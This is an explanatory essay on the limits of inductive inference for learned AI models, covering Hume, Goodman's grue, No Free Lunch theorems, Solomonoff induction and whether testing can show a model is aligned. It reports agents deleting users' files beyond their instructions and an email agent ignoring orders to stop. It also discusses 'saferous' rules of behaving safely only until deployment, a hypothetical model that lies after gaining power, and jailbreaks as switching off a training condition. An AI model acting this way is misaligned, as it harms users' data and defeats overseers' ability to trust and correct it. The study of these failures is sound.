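# The Limits of Inductive Inference in Learned AI Models: Human Preferences and the Effects of Actions

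## Two inferences a learned model must make, and the old problem of induction

An inductive inference is a conclusion about unobserved cases drawn from observed ones that do not logically guarantee it. Weather forecasts and medical diagnoses rest on such inferences, and so does machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes the whole field as extrapolating from seen data to unseen data, where deductive logic alone establishes nothing about how the two relate. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what could justify such inferences. An AI system that acts on people's behalf has to make two of them, one about what those people want and one about what its own actions will bring about.

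### Tidying a shared drive

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an AI assistant to tidy the office's shared drive, and the assistant finds a folder called "old drafts" that nobody has opened for fourteen months. Whether it should delete the folder depends partly on the owner, who may regard the drafts as rubbish or may be keeping them for a dispute with a client. It also depends on what the deletion would do. A spreadsheet elsewhere on the drive may draw its figures from a file in the folder, in which case deleting the folder would break the accounts. The owner said only "tidy up", so the assistant has to infer both the owner's wishes and the effects of deletion from what it learned elsewhere and what it can see on the drive.

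Either inference can fail while the other succeeds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a 2026 incident in which a developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone, so there was little doubt about what the developer wanted. Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last required clearing out an old test environment that contained 614 "junctions", which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The agent misjudged what its action would do, followed the pointers, and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

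A model can also be wrong about what the user wants. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports OpenAI's own published finding that GPT-5.6 could treat an action as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. A model that does this is inferring what the user wants from the user's silence, and the inference is often false. The damage alone may not show which inference went wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. A loss like that could come from misreading the request or from misjudging what a command would do.

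### Hume's argument

The classic statement of the difficulty is in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a book the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1748. Hume argued that only experience teaches us what effects things have. Adam, he wrote, could not have worked out from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him, however good his reasoning. Hume then asked what reasoning leads us from the fact that bread nourished us before to the expectation that a similar-looking loaf will nourish us too.

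Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, an encyclopedia article, lays the argument out in premises. Slightly condensed, they run:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, working by pure reasoning without appeal to observation, or probable, drawing on experience.
2. An inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle.
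3. No demonstrative argument establishes the principle, because denying it involves no contradiction. The course of nature might change.
4. Any argument from experience for the principle already assumes it, and an argument may not assume what it sets out to establish.
5. So no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the unobserved one.
6. An inference with no such chain behind it is not justified.

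Induction is not deductively valid because of premise 3: a prediction can be false even when the observations behind it are true. Premise 4 rules out defending induction by its past success. Induction has worked very well so far, but concluding that it will keep working is another induction. Similarly, a company can sensibly infer from a thousand safely tidied drives that the next one will be tidied safely, but those thousand cases don't prove it.

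Philosophers have disputed nearly every step of Hume's argument. Kant held that pure reason can establish some truths that can be denied without contradiction. Others concede that nothing proves the next loaf will nourish, but look for a demonstrative argument that it *probably* will. Henderson notes that some recent commentators think Hume never meant to assert the sixth step. On their reading, he was explaining that expectations come from custom or habit, not judging whether they are justified. These disputes concern justification and don't close the gap between observation and prediction. A human office manager faces the same gap as an AI assistant, so Hume's argument gives no reason to trust the assistant less than the manager. Hume himself thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

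One of Hume's remarks does bear directly on the deleted files. He worried that new objects "may be only in appearance similar" to the old ones and have different powers. A junction, for example, looks like an ordinary folder but behaves differently. Hume also observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects every egg to taste the same. Only some resemblances are a good guide to the next case, and the Uniformity Principle doesn't help us identify them.

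### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made that gap a separate problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). His example uses a future time *t*, say the first moment of 2036. A thing is *grue* if and only if either someone observes it before *t* and it is green, or nobody observes it before *t* and it is blue.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Everyone who examined one did so before 2036, so every one of those emeralds is also grue. Ten thousand green emeralds are ten thousand grue emeralds. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same supporting instances and no counterexamples, and they disagree about a stone that a miner digs up in 2037. By the green hypothesis it will be green; by the grue hypothesis, blue. (No stone changes colour under the grue hypothesis, which is a common misreading. The ones that come to light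 later are simply blue.)

Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a partner term, *bleen*, for things that are either observed before *t* and blue, or not observed before *t* and green. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" is the word that depends on a date.

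Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its past instances support predictions about new ones, and held that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning it has a long record of use in successful predictions. Richard Swinburne objected that a person can tell that a thing is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell that it is grue. W. V. O. Quine suggested that natural selection had shaped people's sense of similarity to fit the world. These replies partly explain why humans project "green", but they do not settle which predicates a neural network will project, since it has no evolutionary history of that kind. A network that learns from human writing may well pick up human habits of projection, but only experiment can show to what extent.

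The condition that separates the two hypotheses need not be a date. For example, the hypotheses could be "the owner wants files deleted once a year has passed without use" and "the owner wants files deleted once a year has passed without use, unless they concern a legal dispute". If the firm has never had a dispute, every deletion the owner ever approved supports both. The second is a grue-like hypothesis, one that agrees with the ordinary hypothesis on all data so far but differs once some condition changes. It may well be the true one. People's preferences have many exceptions that have not come up yet, so a learner cannot avoid mistakes by rejecting every hypothesis with an "unless" in it. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well, and the No Free Lunch theorems show mathematically why it needs one.

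### Two kinds of underdetermination

Green and grue are a case of underdetermination, in which several incompatible hypotheses fit all the available data. Sometimes this happens only because there is too little data. An assistant that has watched the owner decide about three old invoices can infer little about how often she keeps invoices, but after three thousand decisions it can infer a good deal, and most of the rival estimates no longer fit the data.

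In other cases more of the same data never helps. Suppose a receipt shows only a total of $10 for apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Six combinations fit, from ten apples and no oranges to five oranges and no apples, and rereading the total can't rule any of them out. Counting the fruit can. If there are seven pieces, the purchase was four apples and three oranges. A quantity is called *identifiable* if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, would recover it. Here the purchase is identifiable from the total and the count together, but not from the total alone.

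Whether more data helps therefore depends on the kind of data. No number of emeralds observed before 2036 can separate green from grue, but a single emerald found afterwards can, although a defender of grue may then pick a later date. One careful trial on a spare machine can likewise show what deleting through a junction does, which no number of records from drives without junctions can show. It is less clear what data would reveal the owner's wants, since a record of what she deleted does not mark which deletions she regretted. Theorems address how much anyone can infer about wants from behaviour. Effects bring a further complication, because seeing what usually accompanies a missing folder differs from knowing what will happen if one removes it.

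Underdetermination is worth worrying about when the rival theory is a serious candidate and recommends a different action. The exception for legal disputes meets both conditions. Many rivals don't, because anyone can add "except when nobody is looking" to any theory and get a rival that no observation refutes. If that were enough to cast doubt on a theory, it would cast doubt on every theory, including those of physics.

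### How a network learns, and from what

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Text or images go in as numbers, and numbers that encode an answer come out. To train the network, a program runs an example through the formula and measures how far the output is from the desired one. This measure is the loss. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

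new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Training repeats this a very large number of times. The loss measures only how well the model fits the examples, and many different settings of the weights can fit the same examples while giving different answers on other inputs.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Later stages adjust it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the training data for one such model: public internet data, information from partner organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. That model learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

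The *training distribution* is the source of the examples, including how often each kind turns up. A case is *out of distribution* if its kind was absent from the training data or very rare there. If an agent's training contained millions of ordinary folders and almost no junctions, a junction is out of distribution for it, even though it looks like any other folder. People who test agents face the same problem. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an email agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked as intended. On her real inbox, TechRadar reports, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages while she told it to stop. She had predicted how the agent would handle one kind of inbox from how it handled another. No training method avoids this kind of inference, because a model must always generalise from finitely many preferences, examples or principles to situations that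 its training did not include, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out.

Two more terms tie wants and effects together. A *reward function* is a rule giving each situation or action a number for how good it is, which here represents what the owner wants. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A good policy picks the action *a* with the highest expected reward,

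V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × R(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and R(*o*) is its reward. R holds the answer about wants and P the answer about effects.

An error in either inference can lead the assistant to delete when it should leave the folder alone. In an invented example, a clean deletion is worth +1, losing live files −1,000, and leaving the folder alone 0. If the true chance of hitting live files is 1 in 100, deletion is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the assistant should leave the folder alone. An assistant that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 gets about +0.9 and deletes. So does one that has the chance right but values the loss to the owner at only −10. Present-day assistants do not necessarily make this calculation, since a network can choose an action without separate internal estimates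 of P and R. The formula describes what their behaviour has to get right, however they choose their actions.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that an AI model "can't really know" what people want or what its actions will do may be making any of three claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

It may mean that the inference cannot be certain. Hume's third premise is enough to show this. The same is true of every prediction about the world, including that the sun will rise tomorrow, and better models will not change it. We also cannot tell from this how often the predictions turn out wrong.

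A stronger claim is that the wants or effects in question are not identifiable from a given kind of data, so even a flawless learner with unlimited data of that kind could not determine them. This claim is meaningful only once the data and assumptions are stated, and it needs a proof, or at least two serious rival hypotheses that the data cannot distinguish. Where it holds, determining the wants or effects requires a different kind of data or a further assumption. Sometimes neither is necessary. For example, in Newton's mechanics no experiment can reveal whether the whole solar system is at rest or moving at constant velocity, but engineers don't need to know.

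Or the speaker may mean that models get it wrong in practice, which can be checked by counting errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on why GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model had full access to the machine and no protective sandbox, tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. The effects of such commands are identifiable, since programmers have documented them many times, but the model still made the mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than its predecessor did, though the rates were still low in absolute terms. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including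 ones that cause data loss. That improvement is evidence about reliability, but it doesn't change Hume's premises and could not overturn a proof that some kind of data fails to identify what a person wants.

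## Why every learner needs assumptions that data cannot supply

The No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory, rest on a counting argument and support much the same conclusion as Goodman's riddle, without the odd word and date that can make the riddle look like a trick. If a learner beats guesswork on some problems, it must do worse than guesswork on others, and the examples it has seen do not show which kind it faces.

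### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a learner has to find a rule that gives each of *n* possible inputs one of *k* possible outputs, and it has seen the correct output for *m* of the inputs. A candidate rule has no freedom at those *m* inputs. At each of the other *n* − *m* it can give any of the *k* outputs, whatever it gives elsewhere. The number of rules that fit everything seen so far is therefore

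k × k × … × k = k^(n−m).

Choosing an output for one unseen input fixes one more entry, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules agree with that choice. This number is the same for every output. Each possible output is therefore given by exactly one in *k* of the fitting rules, which completes the proof.

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a case in which inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic "mod 19", meaning that counting starts again at 0 after 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Each of the 16 remaining inputs could go to any of the 19 values, so 19^16 rules fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send it to each of the other values.

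Nearly everyone guesses the rule f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But consider

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) mod 19.

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the added product is zero and g agrees with f. At 0, the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352. Adding 361, which is 19 × 19, gives 9, so g sends 0 to 9. The rule g is like grue, except that its definition doesn't mention a date.

Standard statistical methods don't remove the difficulty. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each rule and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. If it starts by treating all rules as equally probable, after the three examples it still gives each possible answer for 0 a probability of 1/19. A statistician might instead hold some examples back, draw random rules that fit the rest, and keep the first one that also fits the held-back examples. But that rule's answers for inputs outside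 the examples are still random.

Textbooks advise choosing from a small family of rules, because a rule from a small family that fits many examples will probably do about as well on new examples of the same kind. The straight-line rules *ax* + *b* form a small family of 19 × 19 = 361 rules, including *f*. But *g* belongs to a family of the same size, the rules *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. The theory gives a reason to choose a small family, but no way to identify which small family contains a good rule. Preferring low powers of *x* is sensible, but it works badly for the rule that sends 0–9 to 0 and 10–18 to 10, which most people would also call simple.

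The count treats all rules as equally likely, though in the real world some are probably likelier than others. Specifying which rules are likelier supplies an inductive bias, and the theorem shows only that some such bias is needed. The result also does not depend on treating all rules as equally likely. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-Induction* (2023), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert argues that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, as many starting distributions favour the first as favour the second. These theorems count errors only on unseen inputs. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that this keeps a method's ability to reproduce its training examples from distorting the comparison.

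### Learning the bias from experience

Perhaps the bias itself comes from experience. People guess f because straight-line rules have worked on earlier puzzles, and a learner could pick up the same habit.

The counting argument also applies to judging a bias by its past success. Suppose the learner has already faced a series of puzzles and knows the complete rule for each. If we number every possible rule, the history of puzzles becomes a table with the puzzle's position as input and its rule's number as output, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. In the 19-value case, there are 19^19 possible rules for the next puzzle, and each appears in an equal share of the histories that fit the past puzzles, even if the last ten million puzzles all had the answer f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues call this meta-No Free Lunch. It expresses Hume's fourth premise mathematically, since the past success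 of a bias supports the bias only for someone who already assumes that the next problem will resemble earlier ones.

Evolution needs such assumptions too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that input unchanged. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all rules in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these survivors gets through a fourth day with a new input. That is the rate expected by chance, so three days of selection haven't made the survivors any better at new inputs.

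Real organisms do generalise, so their starting population cannot have been uniform. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones, which would have made the rules that simple circuits can compute common from the start. That would explain where the bias toward simple rules came from, but it doesn't prove that the bias will suit future problems.

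### Solomonoff induction

The most thorough attempt to state a good general bias is Ray Solomonoff's, published in 1964. It turns Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a calculation on data written as a string of 0s and 1s.

1. Choose a programming language in which one can write any program at all.
2. Treat every possible program as a predictor, which gives a probability to each possible next bit.
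3. Give a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2^(−L). This is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight.
4. Predict the next bit with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.
5. When the bit arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, and go back to step 4.

In the emerald example, suppose the program for "every emerald is green" takes 100 bits and the program for grue, "green if someone observes it before 2036, otherwise blue", takes 120 (both lengths are invented). The green program starts with 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the grue program. Every green emerald observed before 2036 fits both programs, so this ratio stays the same, and the method assigns a high probability to green for emeralds first observed in 2037. It doesn't rule out grue, though, and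 a single blue emerald first observed in 2037 would rule out the green program while still fitting grue.

The method also has a guarantee, stated in *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability *p* to what then happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so it loses almost nothing on a confident correct prediction, one bit on an even bet, and about ten bits on an outcome it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance. The weighted average includes each program with its starting weight of 2^(−L), so it gives the whole string at least 2^(−L) times the probability that program gave. Taking logarithms of both probabilities shows that the average's total loss can exceed the program's by at most *L* bits, however long the string gets.

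The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the choice of language. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the grue program is the shorter one, so the million-to-one odds favour grue. Defenders reply that any such language can run an interpreter for any other, so program lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. But emeralds found before 2036 cannot outweigh these 20 bits, however many there are, because they all fit both programs. Any set of preferences can be presented as a preference for simplicity by giving the shortest codes to whatever one already favours.

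Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, raises a second difficulty. No computer can carry out the method, because it would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output, and no general procedure can determine that. People can only approximate it, and different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions, so people who use them cannot appeal to eventual agreement.

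In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the conflict to Hilary Putnam's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any prediction method that a computer can run, one can build a string by running the method and always writing down the opposite of the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. The string is computable, so another program can predict it perfectly, but the original method gets every bit wrong. No computable method can therefore succeed on every computable pattern.

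### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They propose measuring it from an *information vantage point*, which is all the information a learner already has. Formally, the computer that runs the programs can read a store holding all of that information, and a program counts as short if it needs little code beyond what it can read from the store.

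How accessible the text of *Hamlet* is depends on what the reader already has. The full text is long, and a compressed file is shorter. For anyone with an internet connection, a command that downloads the play is shorter still, and for someone who knows it by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. For an AI assistant on an office computer, the vantage point would include the files it can open, the web pages it can reach and its own trained weights. It would exclude other people's private files and next year's share prices.

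This partly addresses the grue problem. Human writing uses "green" often, so a learner with access to it can refer to green in very few bits but needs more bits to define grue. This is close to Goodman's own answer, entrenchment, except that entrenchment is now measured in bits. It is also open to the usual objection that a long record of use could be an accident of history.

The main theorem concerns regret, here the extra log loss of one predictor compared with another. Write *q* for the vantage point, *p* for the code of a rival predictor and *x* for the data that arrive. Then

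loss of Solomonoff induction from *q* − loss of the rival ≤ I(*p* : *x* | *q*) + a constant.

The term I(*p* : *x* | *q*) is the number of bits of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. To win by 500 bits, a rival must already contain roughly 500 bits of information about the answers. A companion theorem shows that no short procedure, even a randomized one, can be expected to create such information out of nothing. The theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, so even an adversary could choose them.

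This result does not guarantee accurate predictions. If the data are coin tosses, Solomonoff induction does badly, as does every other method. An older version of the guarantee covers every rival at once. It assumes that the world runs on a program, and the length of that program limits the extra loss. Ebtekar and colleagues think this version is weak because nothing in a learner's vantage point limits how complicated the world may be.

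The result also assumes unlimited computing time. One can approximate the method by running all programs side by side and giving the shorter ones more time, but each extra bit of program length doubles the slowdown. Even for a tiny 300-bit program, the slowdown factor exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The restriction to log loss matters more for an assistant that acts. Log loss rewards hedging, so an unsure predictor can assign a probability of 60 per cent and lose little. But the assistant with the folder of old drafts has to either delete it or leave it. If the score counts wrong decisions instead, Putnam's construction again produces a string on which a learner using Solomonoff induction gets every bit wrong. Of two rivals, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1, at least one gets half or more of the bits right, although neither contains any information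 about the string, so the bound fails under this score. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such strings arise naturally and hope for a wider theorem, which they leave to future work.

The bound also limits only the total loss, so a single prediction can still be very bad. In the emerald example, a blue stone in 2037 would add about 20 bits of loss, well within the 120 bits that the bound allows relative to the grue program. If the surprise were a client's files being lost, the good predictions before it would do little to make up for the harm.

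### The bias of trained networks

Nobody runs Solomonoff induction in practice. Trained neural networks still generalise, so by the counting argument they must have a bias. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in a case small enough to examine thoroughly.

The researchers used rules that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 rules, about 3 × 10^38. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which rule the network computed each time. Simple rules, those whose list of 128 answers compresses well, came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. So the bias toward simple rules was present before the network had seen any data.

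They varied this preference to test whether it was responsible for good generalisation. In one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple rules. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made mistakes, then tested both on the other 64. About 18 quintillion rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target rule was simple, the strongly biased network did far better than chance, and the weakly biased network made significantly more errors than the strongly biased one. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

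The weakly biased network still made the simplest rules about 10^25 times more likely than the average rule. That wasn't enough, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the probability of each rule has to fall fast enough to cancel that growth. In the strongly biased network, the fall in probability nearly balanced the growth in the number of rules.

This is good evidence that the bias explains the result in small networks on a toy problem. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether this extends to a preference for every kind of short program in large language models. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that suggests a mechanism. Rules that a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings, so a search that stops at any setting that fits the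 data will tend to find one of these rules.

A strong preference for simplicity also helps to explain why huge networks don't just memorise. A learner can allow every rule but prefer the simple ones, instead of considering only a small family of rules. Wilson (2025) defends this approach as a "soft" bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Such a learner can fit whichever rule is true, but it has no guarantee of doing well on new cases unless its preferences suit the problem.

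### Whether networks converge on natural features

Simplicity favours green over grue only in a language where "green" is the short word. A network's closest equivalent to a vocabulary is its *representation*, the list of numbers it computes internally for each input. If networks trained in very different ways all developed similar representations, that would suggest that the vocabulary comes from the world rather than from an accident of design. A defender of learned models could then argue that networks learn green because it is a natural feature of the world.

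In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on similar representations. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to text networks. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network placed nearest to it, and counted how many of those pictures' captions were also among the ten nearest in the text network. The score is the average fraction shared, so 1 means complete agreement. Text networks that were better at predicting language agreed more with image networks, though the best score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

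They also studied colour, and found roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive in two separate sources: which colours occur near each other in photographs, and which colour words occur near each other in text. This is their most encouraging result for this question, since it suggests that a network trained only on text can acquire something like the human ordering of colours.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found support for only a narrower version of the hypothesis. They showed that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairings between pictures and captions to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, the trend towards agreement in overall layout largely disappeared, but the trend towards agreement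 about near neighbours remained.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether even the nearest neighbours in image and text networks still match when there are more candidates. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. With 15 million, the image network can find a car in the same pose and the text network can find a caption about the same model of car, and these are usually different items. The agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of networks of the same kind kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Image and text networks agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently.

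*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) attributes the gap to the data, arguing that full convergence should not happen because pictures and words carry different information, although partial convergence probably does. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that newer and more capable language models still agree more with image networks, provided that the captions are clean and informative. The relationship held for tests of general and scientific knowledge but not for a test of mathematical reasoning. Taken together, the evidence supports shared categories that are fairly coarse, such as "green", but an exception for files that concern a legal dispute is a much finer category.

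Even complete convergence between networks would not fully solve Goodman's riddle. Every picture and sentence in the training data dates from before the time when "green" and "grue" begin to apply to different things. Networks that agree about all of this data extrapolate from it in the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that this way of extrapolating will be right for later cases.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a different problem, starting from images altered to fool a network. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers at first attributed such errors to overfitting, in which a network learns meaningless quirks of its training set. Buckner draws on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that suggest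 otherwise. Networks trained only on altered images classified ordinary new images well. Training on images stripped of the features that people can't perceive made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. At least some of those features therefore carry information about what an image shows.

Buckner argues that networks may be using properties that people never evolved to notice, and that these may predict just as well as the ones people do notice. This bears on Quine's evolutionary reply to Goodman. Altered images that fool one network also tend to fool others of different design, often with the same wrong label. This weakens the argument from convergence considerably, because networks can converge on features that no human would choose. An owner who sees an assistant sort a thousand folders correctly will naturally assume that it sorts them by something she would recognise,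 but it may be using other features.

Buckner says the strange features could be real properties that humans can't detect, just as some birds see colours in plumage that looks dull to us. They could also be artifacts, by-products of the processing that happen to be informative, like a lens flare in a photograph. A flare indicates where the light is but is not an object in the scene. Buckner suggests checking whether a feature turns up under many different methods, and whether acting on it changes anything else in the world. Networks are also partly intelligible to humans. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people shown nonsense images could guess well above chance which label a computer would give each one.

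### Living with the problem

Solving the classic problem of induction would require a non-inductive reason to expect a network's bias to suit new cases. The most direct attempt appeals to what the world is like. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the world is "massively structured" and that Solomonoff induction assumes only some structure, without specifying which. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They note that although nearly all possible data sets are patternless, such data sets are very rare in practice, and that the problems people care about share structure that networks' biases match.

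Goldblum and colleagues' argument from structure convincingly describes the problems met so far, and it explains why No Free Lunch has done so little to hold machine learning back. But it is circular as a justification for induction because, as Hume's objection implies, all the evidence of structure comes from the part of the world we have already looked at. Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection, and I think it is correct, although their own theorem doesn't supply the missing justification either. It shows that no accessible method does substantially better in log loss, which is a good reason to use the best method available but doesn't give us grounds to expect that method to be right.

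Sterkenburg is more sceptical still, and questions whether Solomonoff induction provides a foundation for Occam's razor at all, or a suitable ideal for machine learning. He contrasts Solomonoff induction with a view common among Bayesians, that any justification for induction is conditional on starting assumptions. That view has critics too, but it fits engineering practice well. A bridge designer assumes, without being asked for proof, that steel will behave next year as it did last year.

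Learned models, like people, face the problem of induction, yet they often generalise very well. Their success depends on how well their biases match the problem, so a bias that works very well for pictures can work poorly for something else. People's wants are a hard case because the simplest explanation of what someone does may not correctly describe what she wants. Good behaviour in training is also consistent with a grue-like rule, "behave safely until conditions change", which Ebtekar and colleagues call "saferous".

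They suggest using their ideal to diagnose a model that fails on unfamiliar cases, such as an image classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them. If Solomonoff induction with the same information would have made the same mistake, a better algorithm won't help and the model needs more information. For the shared drive, that could be one sentence from the owner about the legal dispute.

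## Whether testing can show what a model has learned

Before a company lets an AI assistant work on real files, it usually tests the assistant and infers from the results how it will behave in use. Developers can look up every weight in the network, but nobody can simply read the rule it follows from billions of numbers, so they rely heavily on samples of its behaviour. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of sampling can show that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably acts in keeping with human values.

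### Arvan's argument

The article is a short version, for general readers, of a paper that Arvan published in the journal *AI & Society*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. People can give a large language model an effectively unlimited variety of prompts and put it in an effectively unlimited variety of situations. For practical purposes, then, it could have learned any of infinitely many rules for responding.
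2. The model is too complex for anyone to deduce which rule it learned, so researchers have to observe it. They can try to provoke bad outputs, which is known as red teaming, or they can study how its internal parts behave.
3. These observations cover a tiny fraction of the possible situations. No test has shown what a model does when it really controls critical infrastructure, because nobody can safely run that test.
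4. Whatever researchers observe, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it as well as the aligned rule does. One rule might be to tell humans the truth. Another might be to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie.
5. So researchers cannot reliably establish that a model is aligned, and they find out that it is misaligned only after it misbehaves.

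Arvan adds that programming a model with good goals doesn't help, because the model may have learned a misaligned interpretation of them. He concludes that societies will have to manage AI models as they manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

The fourth step is Goodman's riddle with "truthful" in place of "green", and it is correct. The date in the example has passed, but any future date would work. The problem is the inference from this step to the conclusion.

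### Safe and "saferous"

Ebtekar and colleagues give a sharper version that uses neither a date nor an infinite list of rules. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people put the model to use. A response is *saferous* if it is safe and given while E holds, or dangerous and given when E does not hold. Every safe response in the training data is therefore also saferous, so a developer who trains a model on safe responses is equally training it on saferous ones.

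Suppose a developer trains the office assistant on 10,000 practice drives and rewards it for asking the owner before it deletes anything. All the folders on these drives have English names. The assistant would therefore earn the same reward whether it learned "ask before deleting" or "ask before deleting a folder with an English name". The two rules would first lead to different actions when the firm takes on a Polish client and the assistant has to delete a folder with a Polish name. Holding back a thousand of the practice drives as a final test would not show which rule the assistant had learned, because those folders have English names too.

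Such conditions are quite ordinary. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, work as if they switched off such an E. The model refuses a request in the forms its training covered but complies when a user puts it another way. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as an ambiguity in how models generalise, and unlike Arvan, they don't conclude that alignment is impossible.

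### Whether observation is the only evidence

Arvan's second step leaves out mathematical proof, which engineers use as evidence when they can't test everything. In 1994 Intel recalled processors that occasionally got a division wrong, at a cost of $475 million. Nobody could live long enough to test every pair of numbers, and any finite set of correct divisions is consistent with a vast number of faulty designs. Intel turned to formal verification, which means proving that a design gives the right answer for every input. Such a proof rules out every faulty design, although engineers still have to assume that the manufactured chip matches the one they verified.

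Nobody can prove that a language model is aligned. One reason is that nobody has mathematically defined what it means to act in keeping with human values, so there is no precise claim to prove. This obstacle is serious, but it has little to do with how many rules fit the test results.

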